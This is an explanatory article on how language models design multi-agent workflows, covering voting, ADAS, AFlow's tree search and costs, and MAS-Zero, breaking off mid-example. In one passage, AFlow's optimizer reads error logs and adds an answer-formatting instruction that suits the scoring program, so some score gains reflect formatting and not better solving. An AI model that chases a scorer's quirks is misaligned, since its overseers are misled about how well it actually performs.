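# Automatically designed multi-agent workflows for language models: how the search works, and whether the results are more transparent or reliable

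## What is a multi-agent workflow, and what does it mean to search for one?

A multi-agent workflow is a program that calls a language model several times to complete one task. The program specifies which calls to make, their order, the instructions for each, and which earlier outputs each one receives. A workflow for legal questions might use one call to draft an answer, another to look for mistakes in the draft, and a third to rewrite it. Engineers first built these programs by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also had language models design them. A model proposes a workflow, a computer runs it on questions with known answers, and the model revises the workflow based on its score.

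A multi-agent workflow is built from model calls. In each call, the program sends the model a text, the prompt, and the model returns a continuation. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so the program has to copy any information a later call requires into its prompt. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. An *agent* is one call, or a series of calls, with its own role, instructions and context. Agents are usually less independent than the word suggests. Three agents in a workflow are often three calls to the same underlying model (the *backbone model*) with different opening paragraphs.

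### The building blocks

Most of the parts that workflows combine date from 2022 and 2023. The oldest is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. The researchers called the chain "an interpretable window" into the model's behavior, but added that how to fully explain the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

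Self-consistency samples several chains of thought from one model, ignores the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B and raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. That test is now too easy for current models, but the method is still the baseline that any more elaborate workflow has to beat. It needs answers that a program can compare and count, so it suits numerical and multiple-choice questions better than essays.

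In debate, the samples are no longer independent. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of a model answer a question and then revise their answers after seeing the others', mostly with three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, one agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. The advantage over voting has not held up well. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five agents on seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote over the agents' answers before any debate 76.9%. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Agents in that model count their neighbors' answers but ignore the arguments,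 so the proof does not rule out that a good argument could sway the other agents.

In self-refinement, the model writes a draft, criticizes it, rewrites it, and repeats until some stopping condition holds. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, found large gains where faults are easy to spot. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on writing a sentence that must contain a long list of given words, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on math. The criticism step limited the math gains, since ChatGPT's feedback on math solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the math gains passed five points.

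The last case is a single agent with tools, which decides the next step as it goes. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a scheme in which the model writes a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, then receives the result as an observation, and repeats these steps until it chooses to finish. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of agent from a workflow, which follows a process set in advance. A workflow can still include a tool-using agent as one of its steps.

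### A small workflow, drawn and coded

Three solvers each receive a question and write a chain of thought and an answer, without access to each other's work. An aggregator receives the question and the three solutions and produces one answer. A checker, which the literature usually calls a verifier, receives the question and that answer and returns a pass or a fail with a reason.

```
            +--> solver 1 --+
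question ---+--> solver 2 --+--> aggregator --> checker --> answer + verdict
            +--> solver 3 --+
```

Each named step is a *node*, and each arrow between nodes means that the output of one goes into the prompt of the next. (The drawing omits the arrows that carry the question itself to the aggregator and the checker.) The pattern of arrows is the *topology*. As code, with `call` standing for one model call:

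```
def workflow(question):
    drafts  = [call(SOLVE, question) for i in range(3)]   # 3 calls
    answer  = call(AGGREGATE, question, drafts)           # 1 call
    verdict = call(CHECK, question, answer)               # 1 call
    return answer, verdict
```

That makes five calls per question. The solvers can run in parallel, so the user pays for five calls but waits only for three in a row. If the aggregator only takes a majority vote, one line of code can replace it, which reduces the total to four calls.

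So far the drawing and the code are equivalent. They part ways once the verdict has consequences:

```
def workflow_with_retry(question):
    notes = ""
    for attempt in range(3):
        drafts = [call(SOLVE, question, notes) for i in range(3)]
        answer = call(AGGREGATE, question, drafts)
        passed, reason = call(CHECK, question, answer)
        if passed:
            return answer
        notes = reason
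    return answer
```

This version makes 5, 10 or 15 calls. If the checker rejects one answer in five at every attempt, the average is 5 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 6.2.

In a directed acyclic graph like the one above, no path leads back to a node already visited and every node runs exactly once, so the graph cannot express loops or conditions. One can unroll the loop by drawing three copies of the workflow in a row, but then all 15 nodes run for every question, including the easy ones. A loop with no fixed limit, such as refining a draft until the critic is satisfied, cannot be unrolled. Zhang and colleagues note that graphs need extensions, such as Petri nets and the process diagrams of business software, to express conditions naturally, whereas any programming language already has `if` and `for`. They say the same of parallel steps, which seems too harsh, since the three solvers above run in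 parallel in a plain graph. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) argue more generally for code in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, on the grounds that most programming languages are Turing complete, meaning that they can express any computation, so a search through programs can in theory reach any possible workflow.

### The search problem

Zhang and colleagues state the problem formally. A node N has four settings: the model M, the prompt P, the temperature τ and the output format F. Edges E define how the nodes connect, whether as a graph or as code. The search space S contains every combination of node settings and edges. For a task T, such as grade-school math, an evaluation function G gives each workflow W a score, and the aim is to find

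```
W* = the W in S for which G(W, T) is largest
```

In practice, G is usually the share of questions the workflow answers correctly on a *validation set*, a collection of questions with known answers. The score can also include cost. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, write the objective as quality minus λ times cost, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. As a made-up example, if a single call is right 75% of the time, a five-call workflow is right 80% of the time, and λ subtracts two points per call, the single call scores 73 and the workflow scores 70.

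Even the toy example has too many possible workflows to test them all. If each of its five nodes can use any of ten prompts and three models, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, ways to fill the nodes. Five nodes in a fixed order also allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of arrows, which brings the total to about 25 billion workflows. Scoring just one of them on 100 questions takes 500 model calls, so only a small fraction can be tested, and they have to be chosen well. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the usual method. The search keeps an archive of workflows and their scores, and shows a selection to a *meta-agent*, the model that does the designing. The meta-agent writes a new workflow, which is scored and added to the archive, and the cycle repeats.

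The score is also noisy. On 100 validation questions, a workflow with a true accuracy of 80% will often score anywhere between 72% and 88% by chance. When the search picks the top scorer from many candidates, some of that workflow's lead is probably luck, so a fair report gives its accuracy on questions that the search never used.

Different methods search different parts of the workflow:

| What the search may change | An example in the small workflow |
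|---|---|
| Prompts | Reword the solvers' instructions or add worked examples |
| Roles | Turn one solver into a skeptic who looks for traps in the question |
| Operators (ready-made groups of nodes) | Insert a "review and revise" pair after the aggregator |
| Connections | Let solver 3 receive the drafts of solvers 1 and 2 |
| Models | Run the checker on a stronger model than the solvers |

Yue and colleagues distinguish node-level optimization, which makes changes inside the nodes, from graph-level optimization, which changes the structure. They warn that better prompts can make a poor structure look competitive. If a search changes both the nodes and the structure at once and the score goes up, the score alone doesn't show whether the new structure helped.

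Methods also differ in when they fix the workflow's structure. A search finds a *static workflow* in advance, and the system then uses it for every question of that kind. A static workflow can still contain loops and branches. The retry version above is static because its author wrote the rule for retrying before any question arrived. A *per-question workflow* is built only once the question arrives, and some systems keep adding agents or rewiring connections during the run. For both kinds, Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template from the structure that one run actually uses and from the *trace*, the record of what happened in that run. For an easy question, the retry version uses five of its 15 possible calls, and the trace lists those five with their inputs, outputs and costs.

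### How voting works and when it fails

Suppose five solvers answer a yes/no question, each is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

```
exactly 3 right:  10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
exactly 4 right:   5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4  = 0.259
all 5 right:           0.6⁵        = 0.078
                             total = 0.683
```

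If five solvers are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. Three solvers would give 65%, and 21 about 83%. This follows from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which also shows that voting makes things worse when each solver is usually wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time. With more than two possible answers, voting can help even when solvers are right less than half the time, because the wrong votes can split. A right answer with 40% of the votes beats three wrong ones with 20% each.

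The weak point is the assumption of independence, because repeated calls to one model draw fresh random numbers but share the same knowledge and misconceptions about the question. Liu (2026) formalizes this in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* by giving each question its own probability of a right answer. The first two rows below follow Liu's contrast, and the third applies the same arithmetic to another mix of questions.

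| Questions in the set | One call | Vote of five | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right with probability 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 60% always right, 40% always wrong | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Half right with probability 0.9, half with 0.3 | 60% | 58% | 50% |

One call per question isn't enough to distinguish these sets, and voting lowers accuracy on the last one. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed that on a mix of easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added, because accuracy on the easy questions soon reaches its maximum while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Liu gives a test for yes/no decisions that needs only two calls per validation question. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, a vote of three is sure to improve accuracy, apart from sampling error.

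Using different models helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, on 1,000 pairs. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, which here is about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94% as a panel. However, a third of the pairs came from those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be fair readings. The panel also beat the average judge, which scored only about 67.5%.

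Adding voters does not solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is no steadier than that of ten independent ones. It also proves that a very large vote fails on exactly those questions where shared causes make the typical voter less than 50% likely to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice law exam question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

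That last figure is the best argument for building something more elaborate than a vote. The right answer is nearly always among the drafts, and counting votes cannot identify it, but an aggregator or checker that recognizes a correct solution could. The math results for self-refinement make it doubtful that the same backbone model can do this. A panel of checkers would also make correlated errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes by 28 language models, uses the correlation to decide how many "pass" votes to require when a wrong pass does more harm than a wrong fail.

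### From hand-built teams to automatic design

By 2023 researchers had designed many workflows by hand, including debate and self-refinement. They first automated the wording of the prompts. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) lets a programmer write a pipeline in ordinary Python and specify only each step's inputs and outputs, for example "question -> answer". A compiler then runs the pipeline on a few training questions, keeps the intermediate steps from successful runs, and adds them to the prompts as worked examples. In one case study, GPT-3.5's score rose from 33% to 82%. The compiler doesn't change the pipeline's structure, but later systems searched over the structure itself. DyLAN (2023) and GPTSwarm (2024) adjust teams and connections. ADAS and AFlow (both 2024) use a meta-agent to write whole workflows as code, and the later MAS-Zero designs a new workflow for each question.

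The designers mainly promoted accuracy, but they also promised transparency. Hu and colleagues argue that because code is often readable, searching in code makes systems safer and easier to interpret and debug. Their experiments measure accuracy but do not test those benefits. Yue and colleagues hold that static workflows are easier to inspect and that engineers can check them before deployment. By contrast, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in tightly connected systems a small error can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to find.

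There are three separate claims about workflows with explicit structure, and the small workflow shows what each would require. The first is that they are easier to trace. If two drafts are right and the final answer is wrong, the trace points to the aggregator, though why it chose badly may be no clearer than in any other chain of thought. The second is that they are easier to validate. The code shows that the retry version never makes more than 15 calls, but it doesn't guarantee that the checker will notice a wrong answer. The third and strongest is that they are safer to trust than one model. For that to hold, a workflow has to be right more often than a plain vote that uses the same number of calls.

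## How does AFlow search for a workflow?

AFlow grew out of a criticism of ADAS. Both systems use a strong model to write workflows as code and a cheaper one to run them. They differ mainly in how they store earlier attempts and how much of that record they include in the prompt for the next one.

### ADAS and its archive

Hu and colleagues gave the meta-agent a framework of under 100 lines of Python, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. The meta-agent only has to write one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. The search follows the usual cycle of writing, scoring and archiving, starting from an archive of hand-designed agents such as chain of thought and self-refinement. In each iteration, the meta-agent describes its idea in words before writing the code, and reviews the design twice to check that it is new. If the code crashes on the validation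 questions, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. Every new agent stays in the archive, even if it scores poorly. Because model-written code can do damage by accident, the researchers ran it in isolated containers and inspected it by hand.

The meta-agent's instructions are to design agents that are interesting as well as accurate, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later one can use. This happened on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids. Feedback from diverse sources first appeared in iteration 5, expert critics for particular traits in iteration 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. None of them raised the score much at the time, but the best agent combined all three.

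With GPT-4 as the meta-agent and GPT-3.5 inside the agents, 30 iterations produced an agent that scored 53.4% on multilingual grade-school math, compared with 39.0% for debate, the best hand-designed method. The lead was 13.6 points in reading comprehension, but only 3.7 points on multi-subject questions and 3.0 on graduate science questions, where each score had error bars of about 3.2 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, and that rearranging its calls can't supply it.

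The three best math agents were also tested on other benchmarks without a new search. On GSM8K the best one scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for debate. The baselines look weak, though, because GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought scored 34.9%, while Google's older PaLM-540B had reached 56.5% in 2022 with worked examples in the prompt. On the multi-subject questions, only one of the three agents beat the best hand-designed method.

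Zhang and colleagues object to ADAS's archive, which puts every past workflow into the prompt, marked only with its position in the sequence and its score. As the list grows, the prompt fills with irrelevant code, and a single score doesn't show which part of a program helped. Their example is ADAS's best workflow for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. It makes 14 model calls: three experts, two rounds of retrieval, verification and refinement, and a final synthesis. The "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" in the printed code is an ordinary model call with no search engine or database attached, so its output comes from the prompt or the model's memory. In Zhang and colleagues' test, ADAS scored 64.5 on this benchmark, while a single chain of thought scored 67.9. Hu and colleagues had noticed part of the problem themselves. They wrote that scoring on accuracy alone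 "misses a lot of information" and proposed giving the meta-agent the logs of each run.

### What AFlow may change

AFlow fixes the model, the temperature and the output format of each call. The search can change the prompts, the code that connects the calls, and the choice of operators, of which there are seven:

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Custom | Makes one model call with a prompt written during the search |
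| Generate | Makes one call that writes an answer or a piece of code |
| Format | Makes one call that puts a solution into the required form |
| Review and Revise | Has one call criticize a solution and another rewrite it |
| Ensemble | Shows a model several labeled solutions and returns the one whose letter it picks |
| Test | Runs code on sample tests and has a model fix failures, up to three times |
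| Programmer | Has a model write Python for the problem and runs it, with up to three attempts |

Ensemble takes the place of a majority vote, but a model makes the choice, so it can pick a minority answer.

The launch script in AFlow's public release (didi, 2024) gives each benchmark only three or four operators. Searches on math can use Custom, Ensemble and Programmer, while searches on coding can use Custom, Ensemble, Test and a code generator. No benchmark gets Review and Revise. So a person decided before the search began that math problems call for running code and that programs need tests.

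People can also design much more of the workflow themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, built a system for analyzing satellite images in which experts specify in advance which steps depend on which. They contrast this with AFlow's "black-box discovery". Specialists already know that an image needs correction before analysis, so a search would spend money rediscovering the order of the steps. AFlow makes more sense where nobody knows the best procedure but a program can score the answers.

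### One round of the search

AFlow arranges its workflows in a tree. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch leads from a workflow to an edited copy of it. Zhang and colleagues call the method a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go, which divides effort between promising moves and moves that it has rarely tried. The resemblance is loose. The standard technique walks down the tree from its root, counts visits and passes each result up to every ancestor. AFlow picks a workflow directly from a shortlist of the best scorers and files the result with that one parent. In outline:

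```
for round in range(20):
    parent = select(top_three + [blank_template])
    child  = optimizer(parent, past_edits[parent], error_logs[parent])
    score  = average of 5 runs of child on the validation set
    record the edit and its score under parent
    if the top three have not improved for 5 rounds: stop
return the workflow with the highest score
```

Before the first round, AFlow sets aside 20% of the questions for validation and 80% for the final test. It runs a blank template, a single call with no added prompt, five times on the validation questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most, because those the model always or never gets right do little to separate good workflows from bad ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this filter seems to have removed only about four problems. A fifth of the 617 problems is about 123, and every score in the published log is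 a multiple of 1/595, as five runs on 119 problems would produce.

In the expansion step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acts as the meta-agent, which the paper calls the optimizer. Its prompt contains the parent's code, all earlier edits to that parent and the resulting scores, and logs of questions the parent got wrong, with the expected answers. The prompt also contains instructions to change only one thing, which makes the effect on the score easier to see, and suggested techniques such as reviewing, voting, loops and conditions. In practice, the optimizer often makes two changes at once. For example, the edit that produced the best MATH workflow added a detailed solver and changed how the Ensemble step compares solutions.

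The error logs show the optimizer details of the scoring that are missing from its instructions. In the second round on MATH, it added an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, apparently because it inferred from the logs that the scoring program rewards that form. This is useful, but part of a higher score can then come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

AFlow evaluates the new workflow by running it on the validation questions five times and recording the mean and spread of the scores. It then stores the edit under the parent workflow as a success if the score rose or a failure if it didn't. Zhang and colleagues call this step backpropagation, after the step in Monte Carlo tree search that passes results back up the tree.

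These labels are crude. In the MATH log, three edits to the same parent have the same description: add an Ensemble step for reliability. The parent had scored 52.4%, and the three children scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%, so AFlow recorded one success and two failures. The successful child got only two more answers right than the parent in 595 attempts. Rounds 12 and 16 also share a parent and an edit description, but one scored 0% and the other 52.1%. The 0% almost certainly came from a crash, but AFlow recorded it as a failed idea.

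The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the average score of the top three workflows has not improved for five rounds. In the search on MATH, the best workflow scored 55.1% and appeared in round 5. The top three last changed in round 14, so the early-stopping rule would have ended the search after round 19.

### How AFlow picks the workflow to edit

If the search always edited the best workflow, it could get stuck making small changes to a design with no room left to improve. If it picked at random, it would waste rounds on poor designs. AFlow mixes the two:

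```
P(i) = λ · 1/n  +  (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))
```

Here P(i) is the chance of picking workflow i, n is the number of workflows on the shortlist, s_i is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every workflow an equal share of the probability. The second term favors high scores, and α sets how strongly. With λ = 0.2, a fifth of the probability is spread evenly and the rest depends on the scores.

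Take three workflows that score 90, 93 and 88, with α = 0.4. The exponentials are exp(−1.2) = 0.301 for the first, exp(0) = 1 for the second and exp(−2) = 0.135 for the third. They add up to 1.436, so the score-based shares are 21.0%, 69.6% and 9.4%. Each workflow then gets 0.8 times its share plus 0.2/3, or 6.7 points:

| Score | Chance if scores are percentages | Chance if scores are fractions |
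|---|---|---|
| 90 | 23% | 33.3% |
| 93 | 62% | 33.6% |
| 88 | 14% | 33.1% |

The last column applies the formula to the same scores written as fractions (0.90, 0.93 and 0.88). The differences between them are 100 times smaller, so all three exponentials are close to 1 and the three workflows are almost equally likely to be chosen. The published MATH log stores scores as fractions, so an implementation has to multiply them by 100 before applying the formula. Otherwise, the scores will hardly affect which workflow on the shortlist it edits.

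The paper is also inconsistent about the constants. Its main text gives λ as 0.2 and α as 0.4, but the pseudocode in the appendix swaps the two values, so anyone reproducing the search has to choose between them. With the swapped values and percentage scores, the chances in the example become about 31%, 45% and 25%, a noticeably more even spread.

The blank template always stays on the shortlist, so the search can start afresh in any round. With four workflows on the shortlist, the even part of the formula gives each at least a 5% chance of being selected. A shortlist of four is consistent with the launch script, where "sample" defaults to 4. This setting is the number of workflows to be resampled, according to MetaGPT, the open-source project that hosts the code.

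### A search on grade-school math

Zhang and colleagues published part of the tree for GSM8K. The table gives the path to the best workflow, together with two edits that lowered accuracy:

| Round | Edit | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (the blank template) | 85.91% |
| 2 | Add an Ensemble step | 88.72% |
| 3 | Add a review step that uses Programmer | 91.60% |
| 5 | Add a reviewer that changes answers without further reasoning | fell |
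| 8 | Tell the solver to end with a single number, without units or text | 93.33% |
| 10 | Tell the solver to double-check each step and verify the result | 93.52% |
| 14 | Rephrase the problem | fell |

The reviewer in round 5 could overwrite an answer that several earlier calls had worked out, without working through the problem itself. In round 14, the rephrasing step put too much weight on information about discounts. Neither failure did lasting harm, because the search could return to a better workflow and use its record of failed edits to avoid repeating them. In ADAS's archive, each failure would have added another complete program to every later prompt.

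Simplified, the winning workflow is:

```
solutions = [call(SOLVE, problem) for i in range(5)]
best      = ensemble(problem, solutions)
check     = programmer(problem, best)
return check.output if check.output else best
```

The workflow makes seven calls, or up to nine if the code in the last step needs repair. Zhang and colleagues describe that step as verification, but it replaces the ensemble's answer with any output Programmer produces, without comparing the two.

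The printed code also appears to contain a bug. After three failed attempts, Programmer returns the word "error". Since that is not an empty string, the workflow would return "error" as its final answer instead of the answer the ensemble had picked. If the program that ran matches the printed listings, the search never fixed this, presumably because three failures in a row were too rare to lower accuracy much. A human reader can find the bug in a few minutes, which is an advantage of writing workflows as code.

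The 7.6-point climb from 85.9% to 93.5% also makes the search look more effective than it was. On the test questions, the finished workflow scored 93.5%, only 0.8 points above the 92.7% that GPT-4o-mini scored when called directly, without a workflow. The filter may have left harder questions in the validation set. The blank template may also have lost points for how it formatted its answers, which would explain why a formatting instruction in round 8 raised the score by 1.7 points.

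### Results on six benchmarks

AFlow's original results date from 2024 and used models that newer ones have long since overtaken. With GPT-4o-mini running every workflow, Zhang and colleagues reported these test scores, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Direct call | Self-consistency (5 samples) | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
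| DROP (reading comprehension) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (Python) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

The "5.7% average improvement" in the abstract is relative, and amounts to a lead of 4.3 points over self-consistency, the best of the hand-designed methods. The lead is very uneven across benchmarks, with more than a third of it coming from MBPP. On MBPP, the Test operator runs each candidate program on one of the problem's own test cases and has the model fix what fails. Self-consistency doesn't run the programs. At least part of the gain on MBPP therefore probably comes from access to a test, which a person could also have added by hand.

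The self-consistency baseline may be weaker than it should be. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model except DeepSeek-V2.5, which makes repeated samples nearly identical. Voting over five such samples can't add much, and on GSM8K it scored 0.3 points higher than a single chain of thought. The same setting also weakens the ensembles inside AFlow's own workflows, so it is hard to tell whether it hurts the baseline or AFlow more. Later studies tested voting more fairly and found less favorable results for generated workflows.

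ADAS did surprisingly badly. On MATH, it ended 13 points below a direct call, even though it ran for 30 iterations and AFlow ran for 20 with the same optimizer. Its archive normally starts with simple agents such as chain of thought, so a search that returns its best scorer should have been able to return one that did about as well as the direct call. Either the search chose a weak agent because of misleading validation scores, or the setup differed from the one Hu and colleagues used, but the table doesn't show which.

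To see how much the operators matter, Zhang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K search with only the basic Custom call. It reached 93.1%, compared with 93.5% with operators. During this search, the optimizer wrote its own ensemble of an algebraic solver, a visual solver and one that starts from an estimate, followed by a call that compares their answers. The published instructions to the optimizer already suggest ensembles and explain how they work, so it did not have to invent the idea, although the paper presents this as a search without human intervention.

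The workflows also transfer to other models to some extent. A workflow that AFlow found for HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini scored 93.9% on DeepSeek-V2.5, 96.2% on GPT-4o and 95.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beating every hand-designed method on all three. The workflow found with DeepSeek scored 90.8% on GPT-4o-mini, slightly below self-consistency at 91.6%. These differences cover few problems. A fifth of HumanEval's 164 problems were used for validation, which leaves about 131 for the test, so each problem is worth roughly 0.8 points and the workflow's lead over self-consistency on GPT-4o amounts to two problems.

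### What a search costs

Zhang and colleagues report what finished workflows cost to run on the HumanEval test questions. With GPT-4o-mini, calling the model directly on every question cost 2 cents in total, AFlow's workflow cost 5 cents, and self-consistency cost 18 cents. The workflow was also more accurate than self-consistency. Calling GPT-4o directly cost 64 cents and scored 93.9%. DeepSeek-V2.5 reached the same score for 3 cents with the workflow that AFlow had found using GPT-4o-mini. The paper's claim that a small model can match a large one at 4.55% of the cost comes from this comparison.

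Those prices exclude the search, where most calls are made during validation. On MATH, 20 rounds of 595 attempts come to 11,900. If the average candidate makes four calls per attempt, the search makes nearly 48,000 calls to the executing model and about 20 to the optimizer.

On HumanEval, the validation runs would cost roughly $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini, if each attempt costs as much as one with the finished workflow, about 0.04 cents. The validation set has at most 33 problems, so 20 rounds of five runs make at most 3,300 attempts. The optimizer's calls add to this cost, and they use a more expensive model and long prompts. The choice of executing model affects the cost far more. The same workflow cost 20 times as much on GPT-4o, which would bring the validation runs to about $25.

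The finished workflow costs about a tenth of a cent less per problem than self-consistency on GPT-4o-mini, so it recovers the $1.30 search cost after about 1,300 problems. It costs more than twice as much per problem as a direct call, so a user who would otherwise make direct calls never recovers the search cost and is paying for the extra accuracy.

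## How does MAS-Zero design a system for each question without labelled examples?

MAS-Zero builds a new workflow for every question and needs no known answers, whereas AFlow needs questions with known answers for its search and returns one workflow for all of them. *MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this approach: labelled questions are often unavailable in practice, and a workflow tuned on a validation set cannot adapt to each problem.

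### The case for a fresh design each time

*RobustFlow* (2025) uses the term "task-level" for methods that produce static workflows, such as ADAS and AFlow, and "query-level" for methods that design a workflow for each question. As *OOPMAS* (2026) formulates it, a query-level method searches for the agents and the program connecting them that score highest on a single question, then starts again for the next one.

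A made-up example shows the attraction. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and splitting a question into five steps helps with the hard ones but introduces a few mistakes into the easy ones:

| Workflow | Easy half | Hard half | Average | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call for everything | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 1 |
| Five steps for everything | 90% | 50% | 70% | 5 |
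| The better of the two for each question | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 3 |

Choosing the best workflow for each question gives an average score at least as high as using the best single workflow for every question, and here it also uses fewer calls. A static workflow with branches can provide some of this benefit, but only for the cases its author foresaw.

Scoring a workflow on a question requires the right answer, which nobody has when a new question arrives. A per-question method therefore needs a substitute, usually a model's own judgment. If that judgment were no better than a coin toss, the designer in the example would average about 66%, which is worse than splitting every question.

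### One question, three stages

MAS-Zero works in three stages, called MAS-Init, MAS-Evolve and MAS-Verify. The same model designs the workflows, carries them out and picks the final answer. Suppose the question is how many positive integers below 1,000 have digits that add up to a multiple of 3 but are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. (The question and the answers below are invented, but the procedure is MAS-Zero's.)

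The digit rule is the same as divisibility by 3, and there are 333 multiples of 3 below 1,000. Of these, 166 are even and 66 are multiples of 5. Subtracting both groups removes the 33 multiples of 30 twice, so adding them back once gives 333 − 166 − 66 + 33 = 134. It is easy to forget to add them back and answer 101.

MAS-Init runs four ready-made building blocks on the question: a single chain of thought, self-consistency, debate and self-refinement. For example, debate might return 134 while the other three return 101. All four answers become candidates for the final answer and go into an "experience library", a log the meta-agent reads when it designs its own workflows.

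MAS-Evolve starts with the meta-agent splitting the question into sub-tasks and assigning one or more building blocks to each. Its prompt contains instructions not to solve the sub-tasks itself, to make each one build on earlier outputs, and to let the last one produce the full answer. The first design might be:

```
sub-task                                     block                         output
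1. restate the digit rule                    chain of thought              multiple of 3
2. count the multiples of 3                  chain of thought              333
3. count those divisible by 2, and by 5      self-consistency, 5 samples   166 and 66
4. work out the final answer                 debate, 2 agents, 2 rounds    101
```

The blocks come from a design that MAS-Zero produced for a real problem, with a math professor and a graduate teacher as the debaters.

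As in ADAS, the meta-agent writes the design as code by filling in a `forward` function, though with much less freedom. It may change the sub-tasks, the connections between blocks, and settings such as the temperature or the number of debate rounds, but it may not invent new blocks. Ke and colleagues chose this limit after preliminary experiments, so that each design would improve on the last instead of going in an unrelated direction.

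A computer then runs the code, and the meta-agent reads the output of every agent and sub-task to judge the design's *solvability* and *completeness*. Solvability means that each sub-task gets a reliable answer from the blocks assigned to it. Completeness means that the sub-tasks together cover everything the question requires. If a sub-task fails on solvability, the meta-agent splits it further or gives it a stronger set of blocks. In the example, all four sub-tasks have plausible outputs, but none deals with numbers divisible by both 2 and 5. The meta-agent marks the design as incomplete and adds a sub-task for the overlap, and the second run returns 134.

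This process may not work as intended, because the meta-agent has no answer key. The feedback prompt includes advice for cases where an output "is incorrect", but the meta-agent has to decide for itself which outputs are wrong. The same weakness limited self-refinement on math, where the model rarely noticed its own errors. Agents can also flag a sub-task as too hard, but this only helps if the model recognizes its limits, and Ke and colleagues concede that it may recognize them imperfectly.

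MAS-Evolve runs five designs, and a later one can be worse than an earlier one. Say the third again gives 134. The fourth estimates by proportions and gets 999 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 133.2. The fifth merges two sub-tasks, loses the correction for the overlap and returns 101. (In the published pseudocode, the meta-agent also revises the design after the fifth run, but the program never executes that revision.)

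MAS-Verify now has nine candidates:

| Answer | Where it came from | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Chain of thought, self-consistency, self-refinement, designs 1 and 5 | 5 |
| 134 | Debate, designs 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 133.2 | Design 4 | 1 |

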